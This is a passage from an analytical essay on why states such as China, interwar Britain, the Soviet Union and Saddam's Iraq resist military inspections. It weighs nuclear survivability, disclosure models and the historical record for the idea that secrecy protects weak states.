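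The history covers only beliefs about China's force. To estimate what an attack would have done to it, Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses a simplified nuclear exchange model, which calculates how much of China's arsenal would have survived a first strike and been available for retaliation. He considers a Soviet strike in 1984 and US strikes in 2000 and 2010.

In the model, Chinese retaliation is "far from assured" in all three cases, including 1984, when China's leaders became confident of their deterrent. Judging by this result, their confidence didn't come from a force that was certain to survive. In the abstract of a talk on the same work, published by the Center for Global Security Research (2019), Wu attributes China's acceptance of this risk to nuclear thinking that gives weight to the taboo on using nuclear weapons and puts political control ahead of survivability.

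Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. The study undermines the simple explanation that nobody attacked China because retaliation was certain. It gives less support to the idea that doubt kept China safe, because a model of missiles and warheads can be used to estimate whether an attack would have worked, but not whether anyone wanted to launch one.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China and use that ability to coerce it. Wu objects that they assumed perfect intelligence. That assumption matters a great deal in the example of the 20 missiles. An attacker with perfect intelligence and perfect weapons would destroy all 20 every time, but if each strike had a 0.9 chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would fall to 12%. Wu also thinks that Avery Goldstein, who argued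 that China's weak force could deter by creating doubt, underestimated how much doubt is needed.

### Doubt, horror and motive

The exact odds that a weapon survives may hardly matter, because even one could do so much damage. American Affairs, a policy journal, estimates that a 300-kiloton warhead on a major American city would immediately kill about 200,000 people and seriously injure 400,000. If every surviving missile carried one such warhead to a city, the attacker in the earlier example would expect seven hits and 1.4 million immediate deaths before the inspection. After it, the attacker would expect 0.6 hits and 120,000 deaths, still more than most disputes would seem to be worth.

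An attacker sure of destroying every missile would have no retaliation to fear, so deterrence depends on doubt as well as horror. The more horrifying a single hit would be, the less doubt is needed. If the attacker's leaders would refuse even a 5% chance of losing a city, the state with the small force can reveal a lot of information and still deter them.

This reassurance is weaker if the attacker would settle for partial success. Glaser and Fetter (2016) discuss whether the United States should try to keep a "damage-limitation" capability against China, meaning the ability to meaningfully reduce the harm from all-out Chinese retaliation. A government that thinks nuclear war is coming anyway might attack to limit the damage. It would care that the expected number of hits had fallen from seven to 0.6, even though it still couldn't rule out one. An inspection that seems harmless in peacetime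 could therefore matter in a crisis.

China's rivals may also have had too little to gain from an attack. Cunningham and Fravel studied Chinese military texts and interviewed experts, most of whom saw little danger of nuclear escalation in a crisis with the United States. The experts thought the stakes would be too low for either side to risk it, and that the United States was unlikely to use nuclear weapons first because its conventional forces were stronger. If they were right, the United States had little reason to attack, whatever it knew about China's missiles.

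*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros 2010) describes how China's nuclear force remained vulnerable for more than three decades. A lack of motive would also help explain why no one attacked it in that time, although the Soviet Union did have a motive in 1969, when it seriously considered a strike.

China escaped nuclear attack even before it had nuclear weapons, and doubt about its arsenal can't explain its safety then. Doubt probably doesn't explain its safety when it had only a few poor weapons, either. It may have made China safer once rivals believed that it could retaliate, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing what those rivals would have done if they had known the truth.

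### What satellites leave for secrecy to protect

Rivals now see much more from space than they used to, so inspectors have less to reveal. Wu wrote in 2013 that American and Soviet silos were easy to find on Google Earth while China's were not visible there, though he acknowledged that American spy satellites might detect them. Wieninger (2025) recounts in *China's Nuclear Rise* that in 2021 satellite images revealed three vast silo complexes in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia.

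If satellites alone let an attacker destroy each of the 20 missiles with probability 0.97, the attacker has a 27% chance of complete success before any inspection. An inspection that revealed the missile sites would not raise that chance. The state's only remaining secret is whether it has 10 more missiles, and an inspection showing that it has none would still double the attacker's chance, to 54%.

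Missile defence also helps an attacker cope with weapons that survive. American Affairs assumes that defences would stop 20% of a Chinese retaliatory volley, which it considers generous. If defences had a 20% chance of stopping each surviving missile, the attacker's chance of escaping any hit would rise from 12% to 19% in the case where it knows the number but not the exact sites. Wu points out that China's leaders can't be sure how well the defences would work either.

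*PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a review of texts mostly from 2017 to 2022 by the American research organization CNA, finds growing concern among Chinese authors that new military technology is making small nuclear deterrents fragile. If they are right, secrecy protects a state less each year, so the state also loses less by allowing an inspection.

A state under surveillance can still change what it hides and how. Wu describes missile crews that stop and camouflage their launchers when warned that a satellite will pass over. Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, published by ABS-CBN, cites a 2018 Chinese state media report that the military had built 5,000 kilometres of tunnels to hide and move missiles. It also reports that Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese colonel, said the defences gave China a credible ability to strike back. Wu is more cautious about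 underground shelters, because an attacker might trap the missiles by destroying the entrances.

An attacker may also be able to see a silo without knowing whether it holds a missile. In a 2023 report, the Pentagon counted at least 300 completed silos for China's solid-fuel missiles but could say only that some were probably loaded (cited in Schneider 2024). An attacker unsure which silos held missiles would have to strike them all. This would make the attack larger and more expensive, although each loaded missile would be no harder to destroy once a warhead was aimed at its silo.

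The 1991 Gulf War is a common example of how hard mobile missiles are to find. Coalition forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against applying this directly to China, since American intelligence watches China's missiles much more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's. But in the abstract of his 2019 talk, he still judges it highly unlikely that the United States could reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

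China can also build more weapons and rely less on hiding them. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) cites American government estimates of 200 Chinese warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. In the example, a state that tripled its force to 60 missiles and disclosed every site would face a 16% chance of losing them all, close to the 12% it faced with 20 missiles whose exact sites were secret. A treaty that held it to 20 missiles would rule out this option and make it depend more on secrecy, while also requiring it to admit inspectors.

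## China's claim that transparency favours the strong

Chinese officials and scholars have argued for decades that military openness is safe only for strong states. It helps them deter rivals, but it would show a weak state's rivals how little it has. A 2012 article in the state magazine Beijing Review, by a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, made this case. It used a story from a classic Chinese novel, in which the statesman Zhuge Liang saves an empty fortress by making the enemy think it is full of traps.

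Lu Yin, a researcher at China's National Defense University, said in 2009 that strong countries use transparency to deter others and to pressure weak countries or "even bully" them. Two years earlier, Major General Luo Yuan of the Academy of Military Sciences had said that the right degree of openness depends on the international situation. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, quotes both and notes that the Chinese position leaves room for more openness as circumstances change.

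### Intentions before numbers

Chinese writers think a state should be open about what it intends to do with its weapons, and that how many it has matters less. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese scholars often call this the most transparent policy of any nuclear power. Wu explains their reasoning in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), noting that the United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's, because Britain is an ally.

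The usual Western reply is that armed forces change slowly, while a government can change its intentions quickly or lie about them. Two Chinese authors, Zhu Mingzhuan and Bo Yan, answered that lying destroys a state's reputation and so damages its own interests. The Union of Concerned Scientists discusses their paper in *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003). Their argument may hold in ordinary diplomacy, but a government facing defeat in a war might not care much about its reputation. Inspectors also can't check a pledge the way they can check a count, so a state that discloses only its intentions can't prove that it is keeping to a numerical limit.

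Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University, explains in the introduction to his book with Zhao why Chinese analysts consider weakness so dangerous. American analysts usually start with an enemy and ask what it could do and what it intends. Chinese analysts worry more about situations that leave the country vulnerable, whoever might exploit them. One of their main fears is falling behind in technology, which they believe invites attack.

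*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a State Council Information Office white paper that also covers AI, repeats the argument about intentions. It says that each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose, and that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It claims that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires, but it doesn't give the number of warheads.

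### What China thinks it has to hide

In his chapter in Li and Zhao, Wu argues that China would weaken its deterrent by revealing exactly how many nuclear weapons it has or where it keeps them. Precise data on the range, accuracy and guidance of its missiles would help a rival design countermeasures. But he sees no harm in giving a rough upper limit, which he put at 300 weapons, and he thinks publicizing missile tests would help by showing that China could retaliate.

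A state can safely declare a rough limit on its warheads only if the limit is well above the number it has. Wu had estimated China's arsenal at about 240 warheads in 2013, so a declared limit of 300 would have left an attacker unsure whether China had as many as 60 more.

China's small arsenal did not by itself make secrecy necessary. Britain and France also have small arsenals, but Wu points out that they can safely publish how many missiles they have because each always keeps a very quiet submarine on patrol. The United States and Russia, whose arsenals are huge, have exchanged both numbers and the coordinates of their bases. China had neither quiet submarines nor a huge arsenal, so it relied on first-strike uncertainty. By this reasoning, a state can safely be open once enough of its weapons are sure to survive a first strike, even if it has far fewer than its rivals.

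Western analysts share some of this concern. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, criticizes disarmament advocates for assuming that openness always improves security, when it could sometimes weaken deterrence.

### Mastro's vulnerability hypothesis

Theories of war suggest that a state makes conflict more likely by leaving its rivals uninformed. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro went through more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources to find out why Beijing does so anyway. Her answer, the vulnerability hypothesis, is meant to explain why rising powers in general tend to reject military transparency. She found four strands of reasoning that fit it:

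- The United States is inherently dangerous, because it is a dominant power in decline.
- Transparency raises the risk of war while one power is overtaking another.
- Transparency gives the opponent operational advantages.
- Only the strong can use transparency to strengthen deterrence.

The points about operational advantages and deterrence match the argument about exposure. The point about one power overtaking another may have a different basis. A declining power might fight sooner if it could see how fast its challenger was catching up, so a rising power could have reason to hide its growth as well as its weakness.

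Mastro also tries to explain when such a policy may change. If only strong states can deter by being open, a rising power should disclose more once it is strong enough to benefit.

Her sources are good evidence of how Chinese strategists justify secrecy, but weaker evidence of why China's leaders maintain it. The Center for Global Security Research cautions that the available military texts don't necessarily reflect the leaders' views.

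### Why silence might give a weak state away

The Chinese argument, like Coe and Vaynman's footnote, has the awkward implication that silence is a sign of weakness. *Why Isn't China's Military More Transparent?* (The Diplomat, 2014) says that China seems to have compelling reasons to be more open, starting with the chance to show its military strength.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the general problem in separate papers in 1981. If sellers know how good their products are and can prove it, those with good products will, so buyers will assume the worst of any seller who doesn't.

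The same reasoning can apply to states. Suppose a state's strength is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The state knows its strength, can prove it at no cost, and wants to seem as strong as possible. Its rival assumes that a silent state has the average strength of all states that would stay silent. Any state stronger than that average gains by disclosing, which lowers the average among those that stay silent.

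| States still silent | Rival's estimate of a silent state | States that now disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Only the weakest state stays silent, and its rival knows exactly how weak it is. Secrecy protects nobody in this example.

China's critics have instead taken its silence as a sign of hidden strength. According to Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao, they argue that if China's forces were as unthreatening as it claims, it would be willing to show them, so it must be hiding a huge nuclear programme. A team at Georgetown University led by Phillip Karber thought China had 3,000 nuclear weapons, and Victor Yesin of Russia put the figure at 1,600 to 1,800. Wu considers such estimates unfounded, because China had produced only enough nuclear material for a few hundred weapons. Still, nobody would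 have interpreted silence as strength if the simple example were accurate.

### When silence stays ambiguous

The example assumes that disclosure doesn't weaken a state, but it may help an attacker choose targets or give a rival time to prepare countermeasures. Suppose disclosure lowers a state's strength by three points. When all the states are silent, the rival's estimate is 5.5, so only states 9 and 10 gain by disclosing. Once they do, the estimate for the silent states falls to 4.5. State 8 then discloses too, because disclosing leaves it with 5. The estimate falls again, to 4. State 7 would also be left with 4 if it disclosed, so it gains nothing and the process stops.

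States 1 to 7 therefore stay silent, and the rival treats each of them as a 4. If the cost were 4.5 or more, no state would disclose.

State 5 is stronger than its rival thinks, but it would still refuse to disclose, because disclosing would leave it with only 2. If an inspection harmed it as much, it would refuse that too, even though inspectors would correct its rival's underestimate. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that a state is weaker than it seems.

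The countermeasures that Lindsey and Slantchev describe would give strong states a similar reason to stay silent. But the Chinese argument implies that openness harms strong states very little. Suppose openness takes nothing from states 6 to 10 and three points from each of the others. States 6 and 7 then disclose as well, and the rival's estimate of a silent state falls from 4 to 3. The more a rival believes the Chinese argument, the more it will take China's silence as a sign of weakness.

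Disclosure also has to be believable, and a state that hasn't fought recently may be unable to prove how strong it is, even if it wants to. China's parades show that its weapons exist, but not that crews can use them well. Luo acknowledged this in 2009, when he said that China practises transparency through exercises and parades, while the United States "practices transparency through wars".

A rival also learns very little from a state's refusal to disclose a particular number when that state keeps almost everything secret, including harmless facts. Wu reports that China classified all military and security matters after 1949, when it felt under severe threat, and that many of these secrecy rules have survived out of inertia. The address of China's missile force headquarters was still secret in 2016, although foreign leaders had visited the building several times.

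### A test over time

If the Chinese argument explains Chinese policy, China should have become more open as it grew stronger. Kardon thought he saw this happening in 2010. China had shown 52 new weapons systems in its 2009 parade and publicized a missile-defence test in January 2010. The *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, ran a headline saying that transparent drills "add edge to deterrence". Kardon attributed the change mainly to China's growing strength. But he described most of the new openness as pageantry, and suspected that China still preferred uncertainty to revealing unimpressive capabilities.

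The pattern was similar four years later. The Strategist's *PLA tries its hand at transparency* describes how China let the American defence secretary tour its aircraft carrier and opened military schools to foreign journalists, but still wouldn't discuss its nuclear missiles or cyber capabilities. American officials briefed Chinese military leaders on US cyber doctrine and expected a briefing in return, but didn't get one.

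China had been much more open with the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was far weaker. According to Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao, American visitors saw almost all the facilities where China developed nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites. China knew some of the visitors were intelligence officers. Wu attributes this openness to trust between the two countries, which were close to being allies in the 1980s. The exchanges stopped after a 1999 US congressional report, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Beijing denied the accusation.

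These visits suggest that a weak state need not always hide its weakness. It may fear exposure only to a rival that might exploit what it learns. If so, a state that trails in AI might accept an inspector from one country and refuse the same inspection by another.

China has also accepted inspectors under arms control treaties. Wu recounts that China wanted tighter restrictions on inspectors than the United States did during negotiations on the treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests. But the US Senate later added restrictions when it ratified the chemical weapons treaty, while the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed inspections. Neither treaty required China to reveal how many nuclear weapons it had or where they were, so its acceptance of these inspections does not show that it would let inspectors count its most important weapons.

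By 2016 Li Bin expected China to become more open about its nuclear forces. Commercial satellites and the internet were making some secrets pointless, and international business was forcing disclosures in some industries. He also thought the survival of China's weapons would come to depend on uncertainty about their locations rather than their number. If so, China would probably become willing to publish a total before it disclosed any locations.

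China has not yet published one. In *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019), the Federation of American Scientists found almost no detail about nuclear or missile forces in China's defence white paper of that year. When foreign researchers found the new silo fields in 2021, the government made no comment and state media dismissed the silos as windmills, as Zhao (2024) recounts in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*. Officials later denied that China was expanding its nuclear forces significantly.

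China has become more willing to display its weapons. It notified other countries before it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and a year later it paraded nuclear weapons for launch from land, sea and air together for the first time. Under Wu's distinction, these disclosures help a deterrent. But the white paper of November 2025 gives no upper limit on warheads, although Wu suggested in 2016 that such a document should at least state one, of 300 or 500.

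### The arsenal that outsiders estimate

Outsiders have had to estimate the size of China's nuclear stockpile themselves. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). Hans Kristensen worked on both estimates, so their close agreement isn't independent confirmation.

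China remains well behind the United States and Russia in nuclear warheads. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* puts the American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads and the Russian one at about 4,400. It also cites SIPRI's estimate that China has deployed only about 34 warheads and keeps the rest in storage. If these figures are roughly right, an inspector who counted China's warheads would tell the United States little that it doesn't already believe. Reports on where the warheads are and how quickly China could ready them would reveal more.

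### Why the secrecy has lasted

One explanation is that China still considers itself weak. An article on China-US Focus argues that China sees a gap between its strength and the West's, and aims to modernize its military only by mid-century. China has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, so it can easily defend this view. But the same reasoning would justify secrecy for as long as any gap remained, which makes the explanation hard to disprove.

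Wu's standard, which depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, is easier to test. The New Indian Express, in *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one*, reports that China may have missile submarines on patrol almost continuously, and cites a Pentagon assessment that more than 100 missiles are now in the new silos. If those submarines are hard to find, China is approaching the position that lets Britain and France publish the size of their arsenals.

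Wu himself thinks that China may be about to change. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) reports his argument that greater confidence in the arsenal's safety could make China willing to join measures to reduce nuclear risk. Such a change would support the vulnerability hypothesis, though it would come later than Kardon's observations suggested. A delay is plausible, since few of the new silos seem to have held missiles for long and a policy that has lasted six decades may take more than a few years to change.

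Habit and the political system may also explain China's secrecy. Wu describes a Chinese destroyer that the Russian public could visit in 2007, three years before the Chinese public could. Fear of a foreign attack can't explain why a navy would hide a ship from its own citizens after showing it to foreigners. China also has rules for classifying information but few for declassifying it, so information may stay secret indefinitely.

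Zhao says policymaking has become more closed under Xi Jinping. Many Chinese nuclear experts were surprised by the build-up, and some still don't understand its military purpose. Shortly before the silos became public, senior experts were arguing that the existing force was still largely credible. Leaders who withhold their plans from their own experts may be doing so more to keep control over policy than to protect their missiles.

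Secrecy may also help China complete its build-up. Zhao reasons that if American weapons were the main cause of the build-up, China could have said so and put pressure on Washington, but it denied the build-up instead. It may have hoped to delay an American response until more of the silos were ready. If so, China had a reason to hide its growing strength, and an inspection would harm it even by showing that it was stronger than its rivals thought.

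However, Zhao's own account of China's motive fits poorly with concealment. He thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that China's perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness, as Semafor reports. He also thinks China wanted to undermine American confidence, and weapons can't do that unless Americans know about them. China may have expected satellites to find silos in an open desert, which would have let it impress Americans without the diplomatic damage of an announcement.

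The evidence favours different explanations for different kinds of secrecy. Vulnerability best explains why China refuses to disclose warhead locations, while habit better explains its secrecy about harmless facts. Its denials in 2021 look more like an attempt to avoid a reaction to the expansion. In a future agreement, a promise not to attack might ease a fear of vulnerability, if China believed it, but would do little about secrecy that protects officials from scrutiny at home.

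### The cost of worst-case estimates

Uncertainty about China's nuclear build-up has led some American officials to suspect that China has given up its no-first-use policy and wants as many nuclear weapons as the United States, according to the Center for Global Security Research. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then in charge of American nuclear forces, called the build-up a "strategic breakout" and said he could drive a truck through the no-first-use policy. The Center, however, finds that China appears to be keeping to the policy and probably isn't aiming for parity.

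These officials doubt what China claims to be most open about. Its pledge seemed plausible when it had 200 warheads, but is harder to believe now that it has 600 and won't explain the increase. Zhao warns that if the United States believes China has adopted a more aggressive strategy, it might feel compelled to strengthen its own nuclear forces substantially.

Secrecy can also alarm countries that China has less reason to deter. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in 2003 that ambiguity might help China against the United States but seriously harm its relations with its Asian neighbours. India increasingly develops its forces in response to China, according to The New Indian Express. India would probably react to a larger Chinese arsenal even if China published its exact size, so secrecy accounts for only part of the problem.

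China could reduce some of these fears by correcting the estimates of its arsenal. El Cronista reports that the Pentagon still expects China to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, even though Pentagon analysts found that production had slowed in 2024. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, but it would have to add about 75 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. If the slowdown is real and China means it to last, the United States may be preparing for hundreds of warheads that China won't build.

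## What hiding weakness brought Britain, the Soviet Union and Iraq

Britain in the early 1930s, the Soviet Union from 1955 and Iraq in the 1990s all resisted inspection while they had a weakness to hide. Cabinet papers, intelligence estimates and captured recordings now show some of what they feared, and what other governments concluded from their secrecy. Outsiders can't read the equivalent records for China, which would show what its leaders fear from inspectors.

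### The bare cupboard in London

For more than a decade after the First World War, British defence planners assumed that no great war would come for ten years. *Grand Strategy*, Gibbs's official history of British rearmament, traces this Ten Year Rule to 1919. By the time the government abandoned it in 1932, the services had let their reserves of war material run down. In a memorandum that year, which Coe and Vaynman quote from the Cabinet papers, the Admiralty described some stocks as at "a dangerously low level". The Admiralty considered the shortage acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know about it.

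Foreign governments could count British warships without inspectors, but they could not see how few shells the fleet had in reserve. A government that judged Britain by its ships would have overestimated its strength.

Inspections would have shown France and other countries how weak Britain was militarily. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, the French wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed militarily inferior, but a general convention would have sent inspectors to Britain as well. France depended on Britain, which had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help it if Germany attacked. Britain's navy minister, the First Lord of the Admiralty, worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". At a ministerial meeting in June 1933, a speaker warned that permanent inspection would show France that Britain's Locarno obligation was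 "of no use at all".

This fear differs from the one in the Chinese writings. In these papers the ministers worried more that an ally would stop relying on Britain than that an enemy would see the empty stores and attack. According to Coe and Vaynman, they feared the damage would spread through the whole system of alliances and guarantees that kept the peace. What Germany believed mattered too, because a guarantee deters an attacker only if the attacker believes in it. But France had good reason to want the truth, since it was counting on British help that might not come.

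Britain did not consistently refuse inspection. In March 1933 Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald presented a draft convention that included a permanent commission to supervise disarmament, although Foreign Office officials privately called the plan a demonstration "for internal consumption", according to *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004). France then asked for a four-year trial of the supervision. In early September a newspaper report, *Powers' Arms*, said that Britain was understood to have accepted. On 21 September *Inspection of Arms* (Evening Post, 1933) relayed a London story that the armed services strongly opposed the inspection of arsenals and dockyards. The government agreed to the trial the next day under American pressure, according to Davies. Two months later the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, denied in Parliament that there had ever been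 a pledge to support it (Hansard, 1933).

Britain openly refused inspection in February 1935, when Lord Stanhope told delegates in Geneva that it would not accept investigation on the spot. The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, called the statement "a severe shock to the meeting" in *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*. William Strang of the Foreign Office told Wilson that he and Anthony Eden had argued for inspection, but that the Cabinet had decided against it. Wilson gives no reason for the decision. Ministers may still have been thinking of the empty stores, but the evidence for that motive dates from 1932 and 1933. A French delegate, Louis Aubert, complained that Britain wanted "a blank check" from France over German rearmament while refusing to help find out whether inspections could work.

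The United States objected to a different kind of inspection. In the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, a 1933 telegram that the president had approved, American officials were willing to let inspectors see government-owned weapons at any time, including those in warehouses, but not how factories made them. Weapons stores were what the British Admiralty most wanted to keep closed.

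Hiding weakness explains only part of Britain's long resistance to inspection, because Britain also had strengths to protect. The naval historian Joseph Moretz considers it a considerable achievement that the negotiators of the Washington Naval Treaty kept inspectors out of research establishments and magazines, since Britain had a hard-won lead in anti-submarine warfare.

The conference produced no limits on land or air forces. Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance to monitoring, but the sequence of events doesn't fit this neatly. Germany walked out for good on 14 October 1933, three weeks after Britain had accepted the trial of supervision. John Wheeler-Bennett, who chronicled the conference at the time, thought this acceptance wrecked the talks, because Germany would not submit to a trial period. Davies describes other obstacles. Britain insisted on keeping the right to bomb from the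 air for colonial policing, and it would give France no guarantee beyond Locarno. In April 1934 France broke off negotiations, citing Germany's defence estimates. With so many disputes open, the talks might well have failed even if Britain had had no shortages of military supplies to hide.

The British government then revealed part of the secret itself. On 4 March 1935, less than three weeks after Stanhope's statement, it told Parliament in a white paper that it could no longer safely postpone spending more on all three services. A government can hide empty stores from inspectors for years, but to refill them it has to ask for money, and a parliament will want to know why. The white paper didn't list the stocks, so an inspection would still have revealed more.

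### The Soviet missile bluff

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower made the Open Skies proposal, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet Union then had a very large army in Europe, but few bombers that could reach the United States and no missiles that could.

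American aircraft would probably have discovered this. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected the proposal as spying. His son Sergei later recalled that his father feared the Americans might be tempted to attack if they learned how weak the Soviet Union was.

Open Skies would have done the United States much less harm, because so much about it was already public. Coe and Vaynman find that American officials thought this openness put them at a disadvantage, which led them to favour inspections while the Soviet Union resisted. Still, the CIA warned in a 1951 report that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In a 1959 proposal for general disarmament at the United Nations, Soviet diplomats likewise accepted that inspections were necessary but noted that they would also reveal information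 harmful to security.

Khrushchev hid how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had and encouraged the world to believe it had many. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first such missile, the R-7, and in October it used the same rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite. The R-7 was an impressive space launcher but a poor weapon. It needed an enormous launch pad and many hours of preparation, so the Soviet Union deployed very few. Yet in November 1959 Khrushchev told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

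American analysts had trouble disproving such claims. U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960, but they photographed only part of the country, so analysts had to guess how many missiles were in the rest. The National Intelligence Estimates, which combined the judgments of the American intelligence agencies, show how quickly those guesses changed.

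| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile force in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-year |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The estimate fell mostly because of satellites. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Later satellites covered much of the rest, and analysts found few launch sites. Even the September figure was probably too high, since histories written after the Cold War usually put the real force at about four to six launch pads.

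By then the United States had already begun to respond to the larger numbers. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. In March 1961 he asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarine programme and expand the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The build-up continued after the gap had disappeared from the estimates, and ended with 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. Along with the scare, competition between the armed services and pressure from Congress pushed these numbers up. Khrushchev had exaggerated his missile force to seem equal to the United States, but the Soviet Union ended up further behind.

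On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told businessmen in Virginia that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. He listed 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. The two countries were in a crisis over Berlin, and the administration wanted Khrushchev to know that it no longer believed his claims.

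In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a surprise attack in which a small force of bombers would try to destroy Soviet nuclear forces on the ground. Kennedy never ordered it. Nobody could promise that the bombers would find every weapon, and the Soviet Union had shorter-range missiles that could devastate Western Europe. Khrushchev's reported fear in 1955 therefore had some basis, since American officials did study an attack once they understood how weak his long-range force was. But American leaders took a firmer line over Berlin instead of attacking.

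In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and historians disagree about how much Gilpatric's speech influenced him. Some think he could no longer bluff about the long-range missiles he lacked and wanted a quick substitute, since shorter-range missiles could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Others think he mainly wanted to protect Cuba's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow in April 1961. In his memoirs he gave the defence of Cuba as his main aim, but he also wrote that the missiles would help even up the balance of power.

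Khrushchev already knew the size of his own force, but Gilpatric's speech could have shown him that the Americans knew it too and that bluffing about missiles he didn't have would no longer work. This makes a link between the speech and his decision to send missiles to Cuba plausible. But Khrushchev would have had a motive to close the gap even if Gilpatric had kept quiet, and the American build-up had widened it.

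Satellites also made arms control easier later. Coe and Vaynman point out that talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, while the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972. They attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side check the limits without inspectors. The Soviet missile buildup may have mattered as much. By 1972 the Soviet Union had at least as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, so it had much less weakness to hide and could accept a limit without remaining far behind.

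### Saddam Hussein and the inspectors

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it in Resolution 687 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arms Control Association explains that the resolution made the lifting of sanctions depend on this disarmament and put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had to declare what it had, and a new body of inspectors, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check its declarations.

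Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for several years, until a son-in-law of its ruler, Saddam Hussein, defected in 1995 after a family quarrel. But the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, found that Iraq no longer had such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq went on obstructing inspectors in the late 1990s, when they had little left to find.

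One explanation is that Saddam hid his lack of weapons to deter Iran. The two countries had fought from 1980 to 1988, and Iraq had used chemical weapons extensively. *Beware of Dog*, an essay that draws on Saddam's interrogation by the FBI, considers this a feasible way to reconcile his behaviour with what inspectors found. In an interview in June 2004, Saddam said that Iraq could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's vulnerabilities than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. He also said inspectors would have shown Iran where it could do the most damage.

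The interview only partly supports this explanation. Saddam's remark about looking weak fits it well, but he would have worried about showing Iran where to strike even if he had still possessed chemical weapons. He was also a prisoner explaining himself after the event, and his remarks about keeping inspectors out apply better to the years after 1998 than to his obstruction of inspectors already in the country.

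The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues instead that Saddam was protecting himself from coups and assassination, in *Saddam versus the Inspectors*, a 2018 study on which Coe and Vaynman base much of their account. The United States spent the 1990s secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA placed its own people on the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had acknowledged collecting intelligence through UNSCOM.

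The inspectors had legitimate reasons to visit the places where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. Inspectors had reason to investigate the Special Security Office because it hid the weapons programmes, but it also guarded him. A spy on an inspection team could learn about his guards while the other inspectors were only trying to confirm that the programmes were over.

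The captured records fit Koblentz's explanation better. In recorded meetings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. The pattern of refusals also supports his explanation, since almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites such as the palaces or the Special Security Office. If Saddam had mainly wanted Iran to believe in hidden weapons, he could have blocked visits to factories and military depots, with less offence and less risk to himself.

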